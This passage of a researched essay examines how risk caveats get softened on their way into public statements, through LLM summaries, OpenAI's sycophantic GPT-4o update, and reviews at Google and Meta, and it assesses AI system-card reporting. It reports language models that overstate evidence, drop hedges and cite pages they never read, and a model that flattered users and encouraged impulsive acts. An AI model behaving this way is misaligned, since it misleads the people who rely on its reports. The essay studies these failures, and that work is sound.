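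Statements that triclosan was safe disappeared faster than statements that it was dangerous. The curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24% of the negative statements were left by the tenth person, but only 11% of the positive ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would by then have about two negative statements for every positive one.

Listeners then adjusted their own view. Moussaïd and colleagues measured the view on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and found that people moved a bit less than halfway towards the slant of what they had heard:

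new view = old view + 0.45 × (share of negative statements − old view)

Someone who starts at 0.65, the average in the experiment, and hears a message that is 90% negative moves to about 0.76. She then tends to leave out statements that don't fit her new view, so the next person hears a more alarming version. In simulations of this loop, a balanced message eventually became strongly negative when retold among worried people and strongly positive among people who weren't worried.

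The link between speakers' views and their edits was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.25), and the researchers measured those views only after the conversations. They also had to estimate people's starting views from their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics, because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan.

Still, the simulations may help explain why a risk might grow among strangers and shrink inside a company. The participants were already uneasy about chemicals. None of them had made triclosan, and nobody would have blamed them for bringing bad news. People who have spent months building a model and watched it pass earlier tests probably start out believing it is safe, and each summary may move a little closer to that view. Outside the company, the finding reaches people who may already be more worried, so later summaries could exaggerate the risk instead. No experiment seems to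 have followed one finding through both stages, and press releases can exaggerate for other reasons.

### Summaries written by AI

A language model can now write the summary at any of these steps, and it can drop caveats even though it has no manager to please or bonus to earn. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity or a specific group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice.

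In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Output from Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though broad conclusions were less than five times as frequent, because odds rise faster than frequencies when something is common. The measure is also strict, since it counts changes of tense that can be harmless. Press officers would probably have done worse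 than these experts. Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. When the models summarized abstracts instead of full articles, six of the ten drew significantly broader conclusions than the originals, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not.

Those models are now old, and the newer results are mixed. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that search for sources and write long reports. They scored how far each main claim went beyond the evidence in the report's cited sources. About a quarter of the claims by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 were materially too strong, as were about half of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are uncertain, because a language model did the scoring and a human annotator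 agreed with only 62% of its flags. The study didn't include human writers, so it can't show whether the gap that Peters and Chin-Yee found has narrowed. In another comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people still wrote more faithful summaries than five models did.

The systems often cited pages they had not read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited and GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19%, and Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets. They were building conclusions on other people's conclusions, as March and Simon described. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the systems the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Providing only the documents or only the instruction helped much less.

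Hedges are especially easy to lose when text is summarised or rewritten. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three smaller or older models on summarising medical notes or rewriting them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original degree of certainty for fewer than half of the conditions they mentioned. In about two in five cases they removed the qualifying words, so that "possible pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". They added doubt in only about 2% of cases. These figures don't describe hedges alone, because about a third of the original statements were firm denials such as "no evidence of".

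When Du and colleagues asked one of the models directly how certain a statement was, it chose the right level out of five 78% of the time. So it could usually recognize a hedge, but it often didn't keep one. The models also did worse when writing for patients than for doctors, so they may do poorly at turning technical findings into public statements.

Experiments in which models pass a text along a chain suggest that how much survives depends heavily on the instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a model pass a short news story along 100 times, telling it to share "the important parts". On average, about nine of 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while hedges, quotations and sources tended to disappear. Human readers found text from such chains more credible than the originals.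 Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told a strong model to pass on everything, and at least 97% of the facts survived six steps. A very small model kept 61% to 82%. When Zeng planted a wrong name partway through the small model's chains, it usually survived to the end, so a faithful chain will also preserve mistakes introduced along the way.

### Which explanations need intent?

Feynman saw two possible reasons why NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. They may have wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Either reason could also explain why a company's public wording is milder than its finding.

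| Explanation | Does it need intent? | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty absorption | No | Reassuring caveats disappear about as often as alarming ones |
| Normalised deviance | No | Staff describe a recurring fault more mildly each time, even in private notes, though the evidence hasn't improved |
| Structural secrecy | No | The person who approved the text never received the caveat |
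| Reluctance to give bad news | The messenger knows what they are holding back, but may not want to deceive | The caveat comes out when someone asks directly |
| Retelling to fit one's beliefs | No | The changes match what the writer privately thinks |
| AI summarizing | No | The caveat is in the model's input but missing from its output, and nobody compared the two |
| Deliberate softening | Yes | The editor knew about the caveat, kept it for some readers, and cut it again after a colleague put it back |

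If a company's summaries lost mainly alarming caveats, that would count against uncertainty absorption alone as the explanation. It wouldn't prove intent, because either reluctance or sincere optimism would produce the same pattern.

Comparing what the same people wrote for different readers is more revealing. The private version of Anthropic's August report included the doubt about the factor of two, so someone at the company knew about it. This doesn't show why the public sentence left it out. Whoever wrote that sentence may have thought the doubt too small to mention, or may have worked from a summary that had already omitted it.

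Colleagues can test why a caveat was cut by putting a short version back into the draft. Whoever cut it for length will probably accept one that adds only six words. If they cut it again, they presumably have another reason, which colleagues can ask for and write down. Edits by company reviewers sometimes leave this kind of record.

In his memoirs, Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager at a NASA centre to write down, without discussing it, the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers were between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when questioned.

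An AI company could do the same before it publishes a system card, by asking the testers, their managers and the communications staff to write down separately how likely they think it is that the model has crossed a threshold. If people further from the testing gave more confident answers, the doubt was probably being lost as the finding was passed on. If everyone gave similar answers and only the public text was more confident, someone had probably changed the wording knowingly.

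## What do product, legal and policy reviewers change?

Companies seldom publish the comments that reviewers leave on a draft. Some have become public through a company's own account of a mistake, leaks to journalists, and lawsuits that forced companies to hand over internal messages. Much of the evidence concerns social media at Meta rather than AI, because US states and school districts have sued the company and obtained its files. Opposing lawyers chose many of the public messages, so those messages probably show Meta at its worst.

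### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update had passed its checks. Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also chat with each new model before launch, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone.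 It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured approval, through ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to be sycophantic would do better on it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

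The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the testers had not reported sycophancy, and OpenAI wrote that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A comment that the model feels "slightly off" gives a manager little reason to override a good A/B result. If testers had often felt this way about updates that turned out fine, ignoring them was a reasonable bet, but OpenAI didn't publish how often that had happened.

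OpenAI gave the testers' doubt too little weight, and then had no public document to put it in because it wrote system cards for big launches and considered this one subtle. There is no sign that anyone reworded the doubt. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The public learned about the testers three days later.

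OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behaviour such as deception and sycophancy, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google's reviewers asked for changes to the text of papers. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), the company added a "sensitive topics" review that year, on top of its usual check of papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Staff told Reuters that the policy began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, self-driving vehicles and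 bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, projects that seemed inoffensive were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One paper was about the systems that recommend videos and other content. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges."

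The draft included concerns that recommendation systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the published version, Reuters found, the researchers instead wrote that these systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Neither version is false, because a recommendation system can do either depending on how people build it. But someone who read only the published version would not learn that the researchers had been worried.

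Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The draft discussed how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the company's review, the authors removed that discussion and kept the technical result. Lawyers could reasonably want this, since computer scientists aren't experts on copyright and a plaintiff could quote the passage as an admission. But the cut made the finding seem less important, because readers had to work out for themselves why memorized text might matter.

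Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Three cases are too few to show how often reviewers asked for such changes. The manager's second sentence also suggests that at least one reviewer wanted to keep some criticism.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

The policy became public three weeks after Google's best-known dispute over a research paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and outside researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and can mislead people by producing fluent writing without understanding it.

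Google and Gebru agree that the company would not let the paper appear under its employees' names as it stood, but they disagree about almost everything else. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before a deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He wrote that reviewers found it below Google's standard because it left out relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone consulted in the review, and had offered to leave if it refused. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it.

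Gebru said that Google had fired her and that she had never resigned. By her account, managers called her to a meeting and told her to retract the paper or remove the employees' names, without first giving her written comments or a chance to discuss them. She had asked who objected and why. Other Google researchers said publicly that their own papers had been checked for confidential material but never for the quality of the literature review.

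Any scientific reviewer might object, as Dean did, that the paper lacked citations to work on efficiency and bias reduction. The usual remedy is to ask for a revision, and a paragraph on that work would have taken a few days to write. Missing citations alone therefore don't easily explain why Google demanded withdrawal, though the late submission had left less time to argue. Journals also use anonymous reviewers, but those reviewers don't usually work for a company whose product the paper criticizes.

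The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru among its authors, and the dispute brought it far more readers. It isn't clear whether Google reviewed it under the sensitive topics policy. Dean described the review as ordinary, while press accounts such as Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company* linked it to the policy.

### Instagram's surveys of teenagers

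Meta spent years surveying people about how Instagram made them feel. Lawyers for six US school districts summarize the results in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing that argues one side of the case. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, surveyed 30,000 Instagram users twice and found that teenagers had significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas. In a separate study of 13- to 17-year-olds, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

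Meta didn't publish these surveys. In December 2020 the US Senate asked the company whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Meta answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. The school districts' lawyers call this a lie, but the surveys had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them, which is different from measuring whether heavy users were more depressed. "No" may have been accurate if Meta had never calculated that correlation. Senators would still have learned much more if Meta had added that many teenagers blamed Instagram for how they felt.

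Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Meta's research on Instagram, and The Wall Street Journal published a story about it on 14 September 2021. One figure became famous, but many articles leave out a condition that changes its meaning. According to the original slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they already felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made things worse. iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026), for example, reports that 32% of teenage girls felt worse about their bodies after using the app. Meta's researchers had made a similar mistake when they wrote "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

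Two weeks after the Journal's story, Meta released the slides with its own notes. It correctly objected that the reported figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image, and that surveys of what people believe can't prove that Instagram caused anything.

The company was less careful with the results it liked. In a post that September, it stressed that in 11 of the 12 areas on one slide, more of the struggling girls said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse. Any limits that kept the survey from showing that Instagram harmed girls would also have kept it from showing a benefit.

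The notes angered the researchers. The researcher who wrote the teenage survey said, "It makes it sound like I was just guessing", and particularly disliked a note about possible researcher speculation. Another author wrote that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". One employee separated two issues that Meta had combined. The employee accepted that Meta had to rebut the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for bad experiences that it could reduce.

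In its regular reports on harmful content, Meta also chose to give the share of content that broke its rules, which was more reassuring than the share of people who saw such content. According to the school districts' lawyers, it estimated publicly that at most 0.05% of content violated its rules on suicide and self-harm. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 people in 2021, 6.7% said they had seen self-harm, or a threat of it, within a week, as did 8.4% of those aged 13 to 15.

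These numbers sound contradictory but may not be. If one view in 2,000 shows such content and a person looks at *n* posts, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

At 140 posts, which many people scroll through in a day, this comes to about 6.8%. The public figure is for a typical post, but a parent would want to know what a person experiences in a week, which the survey measured. The comparison is rough because harmful posts are not spread evenly and the people surveyed may have counted posts that Meta's rules allow.

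### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers planned a study called Project Mercury, in which people picked at random would stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and be compared with people who carried on. Random selection makes the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference should come from stopping, which the surveys couldn't establish. The survey company Nielsen took part, and the team thought the study's design was "of much higher quality" than outside research.

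In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and didn't publish the result. The public learned of it in November 2025, when a less redacted version of the school districts' filing became available. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) described a study of Facebook and Instagram. Insurance Journal's copy of the story a day later, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentioned only Facebook. The planned study covered both, but the pilot result in the filing is for Facebook.

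Staff had argued about the decision. The official reason for it was that news coverage of Meta had biased what participants reported. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim" that this explained the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta hid bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies.

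Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the study stopped because its method was flawed, and that the filing relied on "cherry-picked quotes". Legal Reader quotes him as saying that researchers had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, but a pilot showed that the design didn't work. Expectation effects arise here because participants know they have given up Facebook. Someone who has read that Facebook is bad for people may report feeling better after leaving, whether or not the app had been doing any harm.

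The problem affects every study of this kind, and the team knew about it before starting, so it can't by itself explain why they thought the study was worth doing in 2019 but worthless in 2020. The pilot may have included a check that failed, such as a question about what participants expected to feel. Meta could settle this by publishing the pilot, but when the filing appeared, the underlying documents were not public and the company had asked the court to strike them.

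Later work makes it less likely that the pilot's result was a fluke. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from the weeks before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored slightly better on happiness, depression and anxiety (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who left for one week. The effect of leaving Instagram was even smaller. Meta helped run the experiment under an agreement that gave the outside academics final say over the papers, and the result was published, though it took more than four years.

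### What Meta's lawyers asked for

In 2022, lawyers were advising Meta's researchers to change their work. A year earlier, in October 2021, Clegg had told an interviewer that the company didn't commission research and then "deliberately brush it under the carpet" because it disliked the implications.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia issued an *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She had read four internal Meta documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in which researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. In two, lawyers advised researchers to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development, since government investigators could use it. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers'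 mental health because of lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

The researchers had planned to give that presentation to Meta's executives, so the lawyers were in a position to affect what the executives knew about the company's risks, as well as what outsiders learned.

Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defended such advice more fully in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argue that lawyers who review drafts make them more accurate, for example by catching a sentence that presents one employee's speculation as the company's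 conclusion. They also say that companies will stop asking lawyers for frank advice if opponents can read it later.

Some of Meta's slides could have used that kind of editing, including the one about "1 in 3 teen girls". But according to the judge's summary, the lawyers advised removing the passages on vulnerability because they were concerned about who might use them. Nothing in the order suggests that the lawyers thought the passages were wrong, though it reports their advice second-hand, through researchers who may have simplified it.

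Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential. A court can lift this protection if the company used the lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Judges disagreed about whether Meta had done so.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Superior Court, District of Columbia | Probable cause to believe that Meta used the advice to obscure its liability, so it must hand over the four documents |
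| 12 January 2026 | Federal court, northern California | The exception doesn't apply to the same documents, because versions from before and after the advice still exist |
| 15 January 2026 | Superior Court, Los Angeles | Lawyers may advise in confidence on the direction, wording and publication of research, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation |
| June 2026 | Federal court, northern California | Messages in which in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck stay private, but Meta must produce more versions of the deck |
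| July 2026 | Court of Appeals, District of Columbia | No adequate basis for overturning the order to hand over the documents |

Judge Williams found only probable cause and wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. The California judges were mainly asking whether anyone had destroyed or hidden evidence. A company can pass that test by keeping every draft and still give its executives and the public a milder version. A court could at least compare that version with the drafts. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) describes the June ruling, which gives the states more versions to compare but not the reasons the wording changed.

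### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, current and former employees made similar allegations about Meta's virtual-reality headsets. They gave documents to Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Washington Post reported that about six weeks after Haugen's leaks became public, Meta introduced new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment. Staff heard that they could reduce the risk by involving lawyers, so that their communications would be privileged, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

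The most specific allegation concerns a 2023 interview with a family in Germany. A mother said she didn't let her sons meet strangers on the virtual reality headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother there several times. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered the recording and written notes of the son's statement deleted. In their later report, the researchers wrote that German parents and teenagers feared strangers would groom children in virtual reality, but left out the son's claim that it had already happened.

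Meta replied that privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. That could justify erasing the recording, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the claim out of the report, since researchers could have written "one teenager described an approach to a younger sibling" without identifying anyone. A single unchecked claim is also weak evidence of how common such approaches are.

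Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. That number shows that research continued, but not what lawyers did to those studies or how many proposals they turned down. In a declaration that the school districts' lawyers cite, Sattizahn also described the sudden cancellation of a 2022 project on checking users' ages.

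### What the 2026 trials decided

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The jurors found that Meta had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, and that it had harmed young users' mental health knowingly (Ortutay and Yu, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). In August the judge added $567 million, most of it for young people's treatment. Meta said it would appeal, and that it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content.

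A group of states brought a larger case in federal court. According to Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, they accused Meta of knowing its apps were addictive and hiding the findings. Days into the trial in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change how its apps work for teenagers, so the case ended without a verdict on that accusation. Earlier in the year, the judge had declined to rule on whether particular statements were deceptive, because neither side had told her which statements the case was about.

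The New Mexico verdict is the strongest finding against Meta on concealment, but it is mainly about sexual exploitation. A jury can find that Meta misled the public about safety without deciding whether the company's notes on the Instagram slides were fair or why it ended Project Mercury. The answers to those questions still depend on the documents and on how much readers trust the people who selected them.

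### Does disclosure discourage research?

Within a day of the leak, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told senior colleagues that "recent events have made me consider whether we should change our approach to research", according to an email of 15 September 2021 quoted in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this", as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports, and thought it received less criticism as a result. Three weeks later he made a similar argument in public, writing that if people attack companies for studying their effect on the world, companies will conclude that it is safer not to do the research.

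The lawsuits partly support this argument. The school districts' lawyers used Meta's surveys to show that the company knew about the harm, which helps them argue that it should have warned people. Insurance Journal noted that their allegations against TikTok, Snapchat and Google were mostly less detailed. The claims against Meta may be more detailed because it had done more research, though lawyers also learned what to ask for from Haugen's leak. An AI company that tests its models for dangerous behaviour creates the same kind of record.

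Meta continued its research, however. Executives discussed centralizing sensitive research, outsourcing it or disbanding some teams, and favoured centralizing it, according to Particle's *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*. In 2022 the company surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the US thought social media could be addictive. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, after senior leaders resolved a legal dispute over the study. It also surveyed 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries about whether they felt in control of their use.

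The school districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study. One employee objected to giving the study of American teenagers a catchy acronym, because it would make things "sound more interesting when/if it leaks". This suggests the 2021 leak made Meta's staff more guarded. Nobody has published a count of Meta's studies before and after 2021, so we can't tell whether it did less research overall. Some projects may have ended before anyone outside Meta heard of them.

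Fear of another leak also can't explain the earlier silence, because Meta kept the 2019 surveys private and ended Project Mercury before Haugen gave anything to the press. The employee who mentioned tobacco companies had already thought about leaks and worried about what would happen if Meta did not publish.

Zuckerberg argues as if publishing a finding carries the same risk as being caught with an unpublished one. Much of the anger at Meta was about the difference between what it knew and what it had told people. If Meta had published its surveys of teenagers in 2019, with the correct denominators and a warning that they couldn't prove cause, it would have faced bad headlines and probably some lawsuits, but accusing it of hiding the surveys would have been much harder.

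A company that avoids research altogether takes a legal risk too. In the same filing, the school districts' lawyers accuse Snap, the maker of Snapchat, of "willful blindness" to the harm its app might do.

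## How faithfully do system cards report test results?

Courts could order Meta to hand over earlier versions of its slides, but researchers who study system cards seldom have earlier versions to compare. Most of them instead check whether a card contains enough for an outsider to judge the result. This tests completeness rather than accuracy, since a company can fully describe a test that was badly designed, and a two-page card can be right even if it leaves out details an outsider would need.

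### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues started from faults they noticed in published cards, then revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

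| Group | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would be worrying, and what a typical question looks like |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's best work) | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools |
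| Model performance | 3 | The average score, the margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict, what would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results, and whether anyone disagreed |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth one point. To earn half a point for threat relevance, for example, a company must say whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence and say whether it chose that range before running the test.

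In one of the sample answers McCaslin and colleagues wrote, a company announces in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. Someone with an undergraduate science degree would score about 60%. A score above that would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work.

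A company can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement. It gets no credit for information that appears only in another document. McCaslin and colleagues state that the score rates only the reporting, so a company could score well with highly flawed tests.

They say they wrote the checklist because companies had left out basic methods, used private tests with little documentation, and altered published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Some had tested models only with the safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

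Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two of them usually graded each test independently, and the companies' safety teams could object before the grades became final.

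OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The companies often left out different information. For a virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two did the reverse. A card that combined the best practices from all three companies would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

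None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of their elicitation, and no statement of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest some reasonable motives for these omissions. A published question can end up in a later model's training data, and a detailed account of prompts and tools could help attackers or competitors. But one sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out would carry little risk, and it would have helped readers of Anthropic's card, who couldn't tell whether its private set of 33 bioweapons questions called for recalling facts or planning an attack.

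The sample is small and now old, and all three cards predate the checklist. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' cards from that spring would probably have scored lower.

### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the latest edition of the best-known transparency ranking. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which added nearly ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into answering.

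The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell to 41 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and xAI were among those that didn't, so the researchers compiled entries for them from public documents.

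Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues think the reason is commercial, because a good capability score helps sell a model and a bad risk result could help someone sue.

IBM came first with 95 points and was the only company to publish a risk test that outsiders could rerun. But IBM estimated that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, so it is a small model by the standards of the leading companies. The score is evidence that IBM is open about its work, but not that it looked as hard for catastrophic dangers as a company with a much more capable model should.

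The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and five of them also answered its survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Share of its risk indicators met | FLI grade for risk assessment, 2026 | FLI grade for information sharing, 2026 |
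|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | C+ | B- |
| Google | 41 | 20% | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | F | D- |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | F | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | F | D- |
| Z.ai | not scored | not scored | F | D |

The two indexes roughly agree on which companies are near the top and the bottom, but they disagree about Google. Google may have improved between Gemini 2.5, which Wan and colleagues scored, and its 2026 models. The indexes also measure different things. For risk assessment, the experts considered whether a company ran good tests, let outsiders repeat or review them, and paid people who found flaws. A company could do all of this and still publish a system card with little detail.

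The grade for information sharing is even less relevant to whether companies report test results faithfully. Its ten indicators include publishing the model's standing instructions, engaging with proposed safety laws, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. None compares a published result with the test behind it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

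### What is missing from individual results

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues examined individual test results rather than companies. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. For each result, they looked for the settings needed to rerun the test. The basic settings were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also needed an evaluation plan and limits.

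At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

The study also scored how well each benchmark was documented, using a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, or about three fields, but this probably understates how much documentation exists. The study's software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had none. Similarly, a temperature setting that a company printed on page 200 of a system card may never have reached the database. The study is better evidence that details are lost as results spread than that companies never publish those details.

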